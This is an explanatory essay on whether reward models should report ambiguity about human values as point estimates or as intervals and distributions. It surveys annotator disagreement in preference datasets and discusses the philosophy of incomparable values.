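# Should an AI report ambiguity about human values as intervals or as point estimates?

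## What does a reward model report, and what else could it report?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores how good an AI system's answer is. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use reward models because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. The reward model learns from many such comparisons, and developers then use its scores to train the language model further. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

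A reward model usually outputs a point estimate, a single number for each answer. That number doesn't show whether people disagree about the answer, whether only one or two people judged it, or whether even one person has a settled view of how it ranks against another. An AI system could instead report this ambiguity as an interval or some other spread of values. Researchers disagree about whether that is better than reporting one number.

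### How comparisons become a score

An annotator reads a prompt and two answers, A and B, and marks a preference. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes five-point scales with a tie in the middle and eight-point scales with no tie option. Developers who used the eight-point scales still reduced each mark to a binary signal before training, so a slight preference for A and a strong one produced the same signal.

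The step from picks to scores usually goes through the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It supposes that each answer has a hidden score r, and that the chance of someone preferring A to B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

A score difference of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73, and a difference of 2 gives 0.88. Adding ten points to both scores leaves the probability unchanged, so a score is meaningful only when compared with the score of another answer to the same prompt.

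In practice r is a neural network that takes in a prompt and an answer and outputs one number. For each recorded comparison, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the annotator's choice, and training adjusts the network to lower the average loss. If the network currently scores A one point above B, the loss is 0.31 when an annotator picks A and 1.31 when an annotator picks B. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on score differences. It also treats the formula as a local approximation to a complicated feedback process, without claiming that human values are a single number.

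The later steps of RLHF don't use that caveat. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes two ways to use a finished reward model. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that answers with higher scores become more likely. Best-of-N sampling generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the language model. Even a small difference in scores can have a large effect. If 520 of 1,000 annotators prefer A to B, the best-fitting score difference is the natural logarithm of 520/480, or about 0.08, and best-of-N sampling with only A and B to choose from returns A every time.

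### Three ways to reach a difference of zero

Now take one prompt, two answers and three different histories.

In case 1, a thousand annotators compare A with B. Five hundred prefer A, five hundred prefer B, and all of them are sure. In case 2, the developers have asked only two people, who split one to one. In case 3, a thousand annotators look at the pair and every one of them finds it impossible to rank. The task demands a pick, so they pick at random, and the picks happen to fall 500 to 500. (An exact tie takes some luck, but nineteen times in twenty the count would land within about 31 votes of it, which keeps the score difference to roughly 0.12 or less.)

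When the split is even, the loss is lowest where both outcomes get a probability of one half. A reward model fitted to this pair alone therefore gives a score difference of zero for all three histories, although the situations behind them have very little else in common.

With two annotators, the problem is sampling uncertainty, which comes from having few judgements and shrinks as more come in. If one of them had voted differently, the vote would be two to nil, and the best-fitting difference in scores would be infinite, because the loss keeps falling as the scores move apart. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, add a penalty on large scores for cases where the loss has no minimum. Collecting more judgements is a better solution. *Judging with Confidence* (2025), a paper on language models as judges, relies on the fact that the average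 vote of m annotators estimates the true share with a variance that falls as 1/m. At an even split, the standard deviation is 0.35 with two annotators and 0.016 with a thousand.

More data does nothing of the kind for the thousand annotators who are sure and split. Their trouble is disagreement, different people judging the same answers differently. Another million votes would fix the share ever closer to one half and leave just as many people on each side. Siththaranjan and colleagues call the missing information "hidden context": whatever shaped the judgement but never reaches the reward model, such as who was judging. They imagine a company whose chatbot helps students with college admissions. Most of its customers come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The company collects their comparisons, and the chatbot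 learns to leave the grant out, at great cost to the few who need it. (The same paper proves that standard training merges the judgements by an old voting rule, the Borda count.)

A model can report the correct overall share of people who prefer an option and still be wrong about every group. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give a hypothetical example with two groups of equal size, one preferring option A with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2. A model that swaps the two groups' probabilities still matches the overall 50–50 split.

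The annotators who cannot rank the pair face a different problem, called value indeterminacy. Their own values, or value itself, do not settle which option is better or by how much. Their preferences are incomplete, which means that they neither rank some pairs nor consider them equal. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) point out in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that if the task forces such an annotator to choose, they may pick A today and B next week. A system that learns from these picks will treat the inconsistency as irrationality.

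One way to test this is to ask the same thousand people the same question a week later. Nearly all of them will give the same answer if they hold firm and opposite views, whereas about half will switch if they picked at random. A dataset with one answer per person per pair cannot show the difference. The test also has limits, because people who think A and B exactly equal would switch just as often. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, doubts that choice behaviour alone can distinguish these states. Someone who chose Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday may have preferred it, picked it arbitrarily, or started without a preference and formed one by thinking about it.

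*The Specification Trap* (2025) separates not knowing which utility function a person has from doubting that the person has one at all. (A utility function assigns every outcome a number for how much the person values it.) A learner that represents only the first kind of uncertainty will keep looking for a number even if none exists. Whether the second doubt is justified is contested, and some philosophers hold that a hard choice is always a case of ignorance.

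### What an error bar covers

An error bar is the obvious remedy for a bare number. The Wilson interval is a standard confidence interval for a proportion, and it gives sensible results in small samples. When n annotators split evenly, the 95% Wilson interval for the share of people who prefer A is 1/2 ± 1.96 / (2√(n + 3.84)). The table gives the results.

| | Case 1: 1,000 people, sure and split | Case 2: two people, split | Case 3: 1,000 people who cannot rank the pair |
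|---|---|---|---|
| Score difference | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 95% interval for the share | 0.47 to 0.53 | 0.09 to 0.91 | 0.47 to 0.53 |
| After many more annotators | share stays near 0.5 | share could settle almost anywhere | share stays near 0.5 |
| Same people, asked again | nearly all repeat their answer | depends on the two people | about half switch |

The interval for the two annotators is appropriately wide and rules out almost nothing. It is narrow for the thousand people who disagree, which is also correct, because the share really is close to one half. A narrow interval therefore doesn't mean that the question is settled. People can be completely divided, as they are here, and the interval would be just as narrow for a thousand people with no view to report.

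Much of the work on error bars for reward models concerns the kind of doubt in the example of the two annotators. *RewardUQ*, for instance, defines upper and lower bounds on each score, meant to capture what a model has failed to learn from limited human feedback. These bounds help researchers decide where to collect more labels, but they are not designed to show that people disagree.

### Four kinds of report

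A point estimate doesn't have to be a score. *Judging with Confidence* trains language-model judges to report the share of people who would prefer an answer, which is easier to interpret than a score of 1.7. But that share would still be 0.5 for both groups of a thousand.

A distributional reward model reports one probability distribution over scores for each answer. If half the annotators strongly like an answer and half strongly dislike it, the distribution can have one peak at a high score and another at a low one, whereas a point estimate would fall between them and match neither group. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed such models in 2023. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes a version that can produce several peaks. On data with repeated human ratings, it did so more often where the raters were more polarised.

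A reward model could also represent whole points of view separately. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) uses a collection of reward functions, each of which scores every answer and has a weight, with the weights adding up to one. The collection is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the total weight of the functions that prefer A equals the share of annotators who prefer A. For the thousand people who are sure but evenly split, two functions with a weight of one half each are enough. Halpern and colleagues do not claim that the functions match real camps in the population, because infinitely many mixtures fit the same shares. They also assume that every annotator has a ranking and that no function produces a tie. If people who cannot rank A and B picked at random, the method would fit the same two functions at half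 weight each, and the result would represent two camps that do not exist.

A credal set is a set of probability distributions that are all treated as admissible, without weights for how likely each one is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares it to a committee whose members each hold one precise opinion. An interval then runs from the lowest to the highest value that the members give to one quantity. *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* (2026) builds such sets from imprecise labels. Each input gets a set of possible label distributions, and a prediction rule gets a range of expected losses.

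An example with made-up numbers shows how this would work for values. Suppose answer A is candid but cold, scoring 3 for candour and 1 for kindness, and answer B scores the reverse. A person's values settle only that candour deserves between 40% and 60% of the weight, with kindness getting the rest. Each permitted weighting gives each answer a single score, which counts as a distribution with all its probability on that score. Both answers' scores then range from 1.8 to 2.2, and the difference between them ranges from −0.4 to 0.4. Nothing in the person's values singles out the midpoint, zero. Wang sketches a similar system, with several reward models that weigh the objectives slightly differently. The system has a preference when all the models favour one option, and has found a hard choice when they conflict.

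The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that the set contains more information than its intervals. If we add an answer C that scores 2.9 for candour and 0.9 for kindness, A beats it by 0.1 under every permitted weighting. But C's interval, 1.7 to 2.1, overlaps with A's, so someone who saw only the two intervals might think the comparison was undecided.

### The dispute

Researchers disagree about whether an AI system should report ambiguity about human values in one of these wider forms, and if so, which. The case for the point estimate is that a system has to act. Wu and Bodhwani, who want disagreement treated as part of the target and not as noise, grant that condensing it can help when a choice must be made, and Wang accepts that a self-driving car that handed every hard choice back to its driver would be dangerous. Supporters of distributions and weighted collections think the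 main problem is lost information and that probabilities can repair it. In Benavoli and colleagues' model, a machine that learns from an imperfectly rational human stays under human supervision only if it represents its own uncertainty about what the human values, and they argue that it must also allow for incomplete preferences. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, look at the questionnaire instead. They show that a richer account of judgement reduces to the Bradley-Terry model when any indecision is just noise around a score difference, and they would let annotators say that they are undecided. In their simulations, this considerably cut the number of questions needed to learn a person's preferences. If they are right, a better output format will not recover the indecision of annotators who could not rank A and B, because the forced choice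 has already discarded it.

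## How much do people disagree in the preference datasets?

Disagreement can be seen only when at least two people judge the same thing, and in much of the data used to train reward models, only one person judges each item. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) compares several open datasets on this point. HH, which the AI company Anthropic released in 2022, holds 169,352 comparisons from 115 annotators, but only one annotator per prompt, so we can't tell from it what a second person would have picked.

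*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes PRISM, a 2024 dataset with a much wider range of people. About 1,500 participants from 75 countries filled in a survey about themselves and their values, then talked to language models. They rated the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which produced 68,371 ratings of 21 models. But the participants wrote their own prompts, so PRISM also has one annotator per prompt. Researchers can use it to compare groups, for example older and younger people, but not to see whether two people disagree about the same answer.

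### How often annotators split

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) obtained the individual votes behind two datasets whose makers had published only merged labels. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs of answers. They could call a tie, and they marked each preference as slight or significant. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five annotators scored each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5, and the researchers treated the higher-scoring answer as preferred. Most of the prompts in both datasets come from real users.

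A pair counted as diverging if annotators preferred different answers, unless every vote on it was a tie or a slight preference. By that definition, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2 diverged. A stricter count takes only the pairs where some annotators significantly preferred one answer and others significantly preferred the other. It comes to 11% for MultiPref and 15% for HelpSteer2. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which chance scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 1, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2. (Anyone who had worked from the standard public version of HelpSteer2 would have seen less disagreement, because its makers removed the samples with the most of it.)

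*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) collects judgements of safety from far more people per item. 123 raters in the United States, spread across ages and ethnic groups, each answered 16 safety questions about the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. Removing 19 raters for poor work left 104 ratings per conversation. A companion set has 990 conversations, each rated by 60 to 70 people drawn from the United States and India.

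Just over 60% of the ratings in the smaller set were safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure. Those totals don't prove disagreement, since unanimous raters would produce much the same figures if they found a third of the conversations unsafe. A comparison with experts is more informative. A trust-and-safety expert labelled each conversation and five others checked the label. The crowd's majority differed from the expert label on 34% of the conversations. The expert label was unsafe and the majority safe in 30% of all conversations, and the reverse was true in 4%. The crowd's leniency is surprising because a single "yes" to any of the 16 questions made a rater's overall verdict unsafe.

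### What they disagree about

Zhang, Wang and colleagues read samples of the diverging pairs and sorted the reasons for divergence into ten categories. A pair could have several reasons, so each column below adds up to about 160%.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| The task is ambiguous | 20% | 22% |
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
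| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both answers refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Length is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. One user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the annotators had to choose between an answer of 356 words and one of 53. A task counts as ambiguous when both answers fit a sensible reading of it. For example, when a user told a chatbot to pretend to be a database server, one answer described the server and the other started to behave like one. The last row covers mistakes in the AI's answers, which some annotators miss or forgive, but not slips by the annotators themselves.

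Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual taste rather than annotator error. Their evidence is indirect, because they inferred the reasons for disagreement from the texts. When three of the researchers labelled the same 50 new pairs from each dataset, their agreement was moderate (a kappa just under 0.6). In a sample of 100 pairs, a share of 20% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points. They also couldn't tell from reading a pair whether an annotator would make the same choice a week later.

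The table also suggests that the 39% is not a measure of conflict over values, because some of the disagreements have other causes. Two people who understood an ambiguous request differently might agree completely once the user had explained it. Others differ about headings and bullet points. The standard reward models that the researchers trained favoured one answer about as decisively when people disagreed about a pair as when they agreed.

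### The answers on the screen

Annotators can only choose among the answers researchers show them. Developers usually collect candidate answers by drawing several independent samples from one or more language models. Zhang, Milli and colleagues compared such answers on two dimensions from international research on values, and found that they express much the same values. The first dimension runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational ones. The second goes from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression.

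When the researchers drew four answers independently to an everyday prompt, on average only 15% of the sets contained an answer that leaned towards traditional values, and 30% contained one that leaned towards survival values. When they instead asked a model to write four answers in one go that "represent diverse values", the figures rose to 60% and 53%. They give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want an answer that affirms their faith, and others would want a secular one. If all four candidate answers are secular, the annotations won't show that difference, however large it is.

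The same team used the second method to build Community Alignment, which first appeared in 2025. It contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and 66% of the comparisons are not in English. At each turn, an annotator picked one of four answers. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same set of answers, so the data show how opinion divides on a single item.

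Disagreement rates from Community Alignment and MultiPref would not be comparable, because Community Alignment deliberately sought out answers that divide people. Its instructions for generating the shared prompts also excluded the most contested subjects, including politics, health and human rights. Every annotator also needed some English, because the task instructions were in English for all five countries.

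### Between countries or within them?

Before building the dataset, Zhang, Milli and colleagues had the polling company YouGov survey 15,000 people, a nationally representative 3,000 in each of the five countries. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing. For each prompt, they chose from four answers: two from opposite ends of a value dimension, one balanced, and one default answer from a language model. This gave roughly 1,000 judgements per prompt in each country.

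The distribution of preferences was similar in all five countries. People clustered around the balanced answers, with substantial numbers in every direction from there. On these prompts, the two dimensions mostly separated people within the same country, although they are famous for separating countries. The 21 language models were far more uniform than the people, and by the researchers' measure, their English answers matched only 41% of human preferences.

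Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAL*, got a different result using different questions. Their data came from the Integrated Values Survey, which asked 156,658 people in 92 countries about topics such as family, work and the qualities children should have. Given one person's answers, a simple classifier could pick that person's country out of five 89% of the time, against 20% by chance.

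I think both findings can be right. Zhang, Milli and colleagues suggest that the countries in their study looked alike because the prompts were everyday and non-political. A classifier can also add up small differences across dozens of questions, so it can be accurate even if nationality is a poor predictor of the answer to any one of them.

Agarwal and colleagues used the survey to make a preference dataset, PLURAL, because they thought existing ones were too narrow. They point out that more than 65% of PRISM's participants are white and over 40% come from the United States or the United Kingdom. Kirk and colleagues also acknowledge a skew towards white, Western and English-speaking people. Brazil and India are the only non-Western countries in Community Alignment. Another criticism of PRISM and Community Alignment is that they record preferences between generic chatbot answers without showing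 the values behind those preferences. This seems fair, given how often annotators disagree over length and format.

PLURAL can carry differences in people's survey answers into training, but it contains no case of several humans judging the same pair of answers. Language models turned the survey answers of 2,000 people, 100 from each of 20 countries, into about 500,000 comparisons. For each comparison, the models wrote the user's question, an answer that the person ought to prefer and one that the person ought to reject, and the people never saw these questions or answers.

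### How much of it is noise?

Researchers rarely ask the same people to judge the same item twice, so there is little evidence on how many split votes come from people who firmly disagree.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test of how consistently people repeat their own preferences. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 cases (68%). The rate was 74% where the original preference had been strong and 59% where it had been slight. With so few judgements, the true overall rate could easily lie between 57% and 77%, and the range is probably wider because the judgements came from only ten people.

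Still, a rate like that could produce many split votes even among people who share the same preferences. Suppose that all annotators have identical leanings and that each picks the better answer in a pair with probability 0.8. One person's two answers to the same pair would then match 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, and four annotators would not be unanimous on 1 − 0.8⁴ − 0.2⁴ = 59% of pairs. That is well above the 39% in MultiPref. The comparison is rough, because the tasks differ and the 39% leaves out pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference, but it shows that a count of split votes can't establish lasting disagreement.

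A better measure compares two rates. Let p be the probability that a particular person picks A from a given pair. Call the chance that two randomly chosen people give different answers D_between, and the chance that one person gives different answers on two occasions D_within. If each answer is an independent draw, then

D_between − D_within = 2 × Var(p)

where Var(p) is the variance of p across people. Take the thousand annotators from the earlier example who are sure and evenly split. Each p is either 0 or 1, so D_between is 0.5, D_within is 0, and the gap is 0.5, the largest possible. For the thousand who can't rank the pair and pick at random, every p is 0.5. Both rates are then 0.5 and the gap is zero.

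*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) comes close to this design, although its annotators judged how similar two answers were, not which was better. They used a five-point scale and later rated some pairs again in reverse order. Every repeated rating fell within one point of the original. Agreement between different annotators was only moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.37 for overall similarity, where 0 again means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. This is the pattern we would expect from stable disagreement, although one point is a generous margin on a five-point scale.

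Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) give the most critical reading of the data, in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They searched PRISM for cases where one person had rated nearly identical prompts and answers more than once, and found 683 such pairs of ratings. In 20% of them, the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One participant rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. They also report that the typical annotator was inconsistent on 56% of their own pairs, which is compatible with the 20% figure if a few people contributed many consistent pairs.

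Among the inconsistent cases, 44 involved exactly the same prompt and answer. Ghafouri and colleagues classed 57% of these as non-attitudes, meaning that the person had no opinion to report, and 32% as preferences formed on the spot. They classed only one case as a real view that had not yet settled. I would not rely on these shares, because the classification depends largely on the content being rated. For example, a greeting gives people no reason for a preference, so widely varying ratings of a greeting are non-attitudes more or less by definition.

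They also examined *PluriHarms*, a benchmark in which 100 annotators rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. On three pairs of prompts that differed in wording but, in the researchers' view, not in meaning, 71% of the paired ratings were within 15 points of each other and 17% were more than 30 points apart. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a rephrased version.

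Such inconsistency would cancel out with enough annotators if it were symmetrical, but in *PluriHarms* it did not look symmetrical. The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful than the other half, and removing the least consistent people changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The scale could explain part of this, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators would produce better reward models.

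People's general views look much steadier over longer periods than their verdicts on single answers. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk and colleagues went back to 530 of the PRISM participants after two years and showed them what they had written about how an AI should behave. 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences, though this is an easy test to pass because people tend to recognise themselves in their own words. The same participants also rated four models and then ranked them in a single sitting, and the model with the highest rating came first in the ranking only 69% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

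Repeat tests also can't show whether annotators disagree because they interpret the question differently. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, each can answer consistently, and their disagreement will look stable. Ghafouri and colleagues note that the solution in that case is to clarify the question rather than model the annotators as two groups.

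### What demographic traits explain

If stable disagreement followed demographic lines, developers could estimate it group by group, and there is some evidence that it does. *PluriHarms* (2026) found that harm ratings depend on the person as well as the prompt, and that predictions for individuals were more accurate than a prediction of the consensus, although all its annotators lived in the United States. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) models a person's preference as a baseline plus separate effects of age, ethnicity and politics. *MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on pooled comparisons from PRISM and from Community Alignment. In both cases, the model fitted the choices of some education groups much better than others, and it tended to fit smaller groups less well.

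But Aroyo and colleagues report that some traits matter more than others for safety ratings, and other results are even weaker. In *Exploring Human Perceptions of AI Responses* (2025), 57 participants preferred a safer version of an unsafe answer to the original 67% of the time. Location, language and experience had no significant overall effect, yet native speakers of South Asian languages were 50% less likely than native English speakers to prefer the safer answer. With 57 people, a difference of that size can be real and still miss significance, so the study is weak evidence on whether these traits matter.

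*PRISM-X* tested more directly how much individual tailoring adds. It trained one model that learned a separate adjustment for each participant from that person's earlier ratings, and another on everyone's pooled ratings. Participants then compared these and two other models without knowing which was which. They chose their personalised model in 31.8% of first rounds and the pooled one in 28.5%. On a 100-point scale, the personalised model scored about 1.5 points higher than the pooled one. Most of the improvement over the original model therefore came from what people had in common. Individual differences may be small in ordinary conversations, or the ratings may have been too few to reveal them, since the median PRISM participant supplied only 19 comparisons.

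Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological and psychological variables explained almost none of annotators' inconsistency, so these traits don't identify the unreliable annotators either.

### How many judgements are enough?

The table below applies the Wilson interval, introduced earlier for the three cases, to the datasets in this section, assuming that an item's judges split evenly between two verdicts.

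| Dataset | Judgements per item | 95% interval for the share |
|---|---|---|
| HH and PRISM | 1 | disagreement not observable |
| MultiPref | 4 | 0.15 to 0.85 |
| HelpSteer2 | 3 to 5 | about the same as MultiPref |
| Community Alignment, shared prompts | at least 10 | 0.24 to 0.76 with ten |
| DICES, 990 conversations | 60 to 70 | about 0.38 to 0.62 |
| DICES, 350 conversations | 104 | 0.41 to 0.59 |
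| YouGov survey, per country | about 1,000 | 0.47 to 0.53 |
| PLURAL | none by humans | no human votes to count |

Four judgements can show that people disagree, but they give only a poor estimate of the proportions. If a population is split evenly, four annotators will all agree one time in eight. Ten annotators would all agree on only about one pair in 500, but the estimated share would still be uncertain by about 26 percentage points either way. Estimating the shape of a distribution, such as whether scores form two peaks or one broad one, takes more data than estimating a single share.

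Wu and Bodhwani warn that finer groups have fewer respondents, and that the human distribution a model is supposed to match is itself only an estimate. DICES has 104 raters, or about 21 for each of five ethnic groups, which gives an interval of roughly 0.30 to 0.70 if a group splits evenly. Dividing each ethnic group into three age groups leaves about seven people per cell and widens the interval to 0.20 to 0.80.

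More annotators would narrow all these intervals, but they would not show what a person with no settled view would have said. Community Alignment requires annotators to pick one of four answers. MultiPref allows ties, but a tie can mean that two answers are equally good or that the annotator can't compare them. The "unsure" option in DICES is similarly ambiguous. To measure indeterminacy within one person, researchers would have to change the task, for instance by letting annotators mark every answer they consider reasonable.

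## Can one person's values be indeterminate, and do annotation tasks hide it?

Letting annotators mark several answers is worthwhile only if one person can really lack a ranking of them. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether this is possible, usually with examples about careers.

### The small-improvement argument

Suppose someone is choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. She has looked into both, expects to succeed at either, and judges that neither would be better than the other. The law firm then offers another $1,000 a year. The better-paid legal career is clearly better than the original one, yet she still doesn't judge it better than music. The original two careers therefore seem not to have been equally good, because if they were, any improvement to one would have made it better than the other.

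The example, apart from the salary, comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz, who published it in 1986. The philosopher Ruth Chang later called the reasoning the small-improvement argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) gives its general form. If A is neither better nor worse than B, and A+ is better than A but not better than B, then A and B are not equal either. Duncan Luce had published a version about preferences in 1958, which he credited to Howard Raiffa.

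Giving each career a single score cannot fit these judgements. If neither law nor music is better, their scores must be equal. Better-paid law scores higher than law, so it must also score higher than music, but she denies that it is better than music.

A reward model trained on her picks would have the same problem in a milder form. Suppose she picks at random when she can't rank two careers, and picks L+ over L 95% of the time. With equal numbers of comparisons for the three pairs, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores put M halfway between L and L+. They predict that she will take L+ over M 66% of the time instead of 50%, which implies a mild preference she doesn't have. They also understate her firm preference for L+ over L, predicting 79% instead of 95%. More picks from her would not correct either error.

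### Four explanations of a hard choice

Donald Regan thinks the chooser just doesn't know which career is better. He holds that if we specify any two things well enough, either one is better or they are precisely equal in value. The small-improvement argument then fails at its first step, because she can't infer from her ignorance that neither career is better. Ignorance also explains why the pay rise doesn't change her judgement. If her guesses about the difference in value are spread widely around zero, another $1,000 might raise the probability that law is better from 50% to 51%, which is too little for her to conclude that it is.

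Raz's own explanation is that the careers are incomparable, meaning that none of the three relations holds between them, however much the chooser knows. He also thought that some relationships depend on refusing certain comparisons. Most people would be indignant if offered money to leave their spouse for a month, and Raz took this as a sign that being someone's companion partly consists in not weighing companionship against money. Chang objects that this makes incommensurability depend on which social conventions a person takes part in. If Raz is right, though, people who have to rank such options in a task must make a comparison that goes against their values.

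Chang's explanation is parity. Two things are on a par if they can be compared, but neither is better and they are not equally good. Her best-known example compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. She starts with a very bad sculptor, who is clearly less creative than Mozart, and considers a long series of slightly better sculptors that ends with Michelangelo. She finds it implausible that one small step could turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so she concludes that Michelangelo is comparable with Mozart too. Several philosophers have questioned this argument. It resembles the ancient paradox that if removing one grain never stops a heap of sand from being a heap, then a single grain is a heap.

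John Broome thinks that the word "better" is vague, which would make a fourth relation such as parity unnecessary. He compares the musical career with a series of legal careers ordered from worst to best. Music is better than the worst and worse than the best. For some in between, he argues, it is neither true nor false that law is better, just as it can be for the claim that a man is bald. His argument relies on the controversial principle that if it is false that music is better than law, and not false that law is better than music, then law is better. Critics have produced many counterexamples to this principle, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Other philosophers defend the vagueness view because it is more economical, since everyone already accepts that words can be vague.

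In the workshop draft *Aligning AI with Human Values*, Chang (2025) replies to both rival views, ignorance and vagueness. Against ignorance, she points out that a person has the final say on which of two teas tastes better to her right now, yet may find neither tastier, even after a slight improvement to one. A defender of the ignorance view could answer that people compare their own sensations badly, especially when the flavours are very different. Against vagueness, Chang argues that we may stipulate an answer in a vague case, such as whether an odd vehicle counts as a bus, but may not settle a child's foster placement that way. Broome has an answer, because he holds that a zone of vagueness can be wide and matter a great deal.

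### What would an interval contain?

Suppose a system reports that the value of law minus the value of music lies between −1 and 1. If Regan is right, this interval is an error bar. One number in the range is the true difference, some numbers may be more likely than others, and more information should narrow the range. A probability distribution would then give the reader more information than the interval does.

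If two careers are incomparable for a person, there is no true difference in value for the interval to contain. The interval only means that the person's values do not rank the two careers. A reader who mistakes it for an error bar will wrongly expect it to narrow as the person answers more questions.

Parity allows a more positive reading of the interval. Wlodek Rabinowicz proposed that one thing is better than another if reason requires us to prefer it, and that two things are on a par if reason permits us to prefer either. Each number in the interval could then represent a preference that a reasonable person may hold. But the endpoints would be −1 and 1 under all these explanations, so the system would have to state which explanation it assumes.

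Vagueness makes an interval's sharp endpoints awkward. Suppose the legal careers differ only in pay, and the system reports that the comparison with music is unsettled between $90,000 and $150,000. This implies that law is definitely better at $150,001 but not at $149,999. If "better" is vague, two dollars can't make that difference. A wider interval would have equally sharp endpoints. Adding a second interval around the first, for cases where it is unclear whether the comparison is settled, would produce four sharp endpoints instead of two.

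A better response to this is to round the endpoints and avoid rules under which a tiny move across one of them changes what the system does. Going back to a point estimate would be a poor response, because it implies one exact salary at which law becomes preferable to music.

### One person, several utility functions

In 1962 Robert Aumann modeled incomplete preferences by dropping the assumption of completeness from standard expected utility theory. He showed that, under certain conditions, a single utility function can still assign a higher number to whichever of two options a person prefers. But a higher number no longer necessarily means that the person prefers that option, because the function also assigns numbers to options the person doesn't rank against each other.

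A set of functions removes this defect. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved in 2004 that, given standard conditions of continuity and independence, there is a set U of utility functions such that

x is at least as good as y if and only if u(x) ≥ u(y) for every u in U

where x and y are gambles and u gives their expected utility. When the functions disagree about the order, the person has no ranking. Two functions are enough for the career example:

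| | L | L+ | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₁, which stresses security | 6 | 6.2 | 5 |
| u₂, which stresses artistic work | 5 | 5.2 | 6 |

Both functions rank L+ above L. They rank L and M in opposite orders, and do the same for L+ and M, which is the pattern in the small-improvement argument. An improvement worth more than 1 on both scales would make law the better option under both functions. Averaging the two functions removes the pattern, because L and M then tie at 5.5 and L+ scores higher, at 5.7.

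The difference between L and M runs from −1 to 1 here, but those endpoints have no meaning under the theorem. Multiplying u₂ by ten changes the interval to −10 to 1 without changing any ranking. It matters only whether the interval lies wholly above zero, wholly below it or across it. To interpret the width, we need a common scale from outside the theorem, such as the fixed range of weights for candour and kindness in the earlier example.

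*Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (Cailloux and Destercke, 2017) describes two uses of such sets. Some methods treat the set as candidates for one definite preference and rule some out as the person answers questions. Others treat the gaps as part of the preference. In one of the paper's examples, an option counts as at least as good as another only if it does at least as well on two of three criteria and trails by less than two points on any criterion. If two options score (0, 0, 2) and (1, 1, 0), the second leads on two criteria but trails by two points on the third, so neither counts as at least as good as the other, and learning more about the person would not change that.

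They also review evidence that real preferences are incomplete. In a study by Amos Tversky and colleagues, one programme would clean up a polluted beach completely for $750,000 a year and another would clean it partially for $250,000. Of 104 people asked to choose between them, 48% chose the complete clean-up. Another 170 people filled in a missing figure to make the two programmes equally attractive, and the researchers inferred each person's preference from that figure. By this method, only 12% preferred the complete clean-up.

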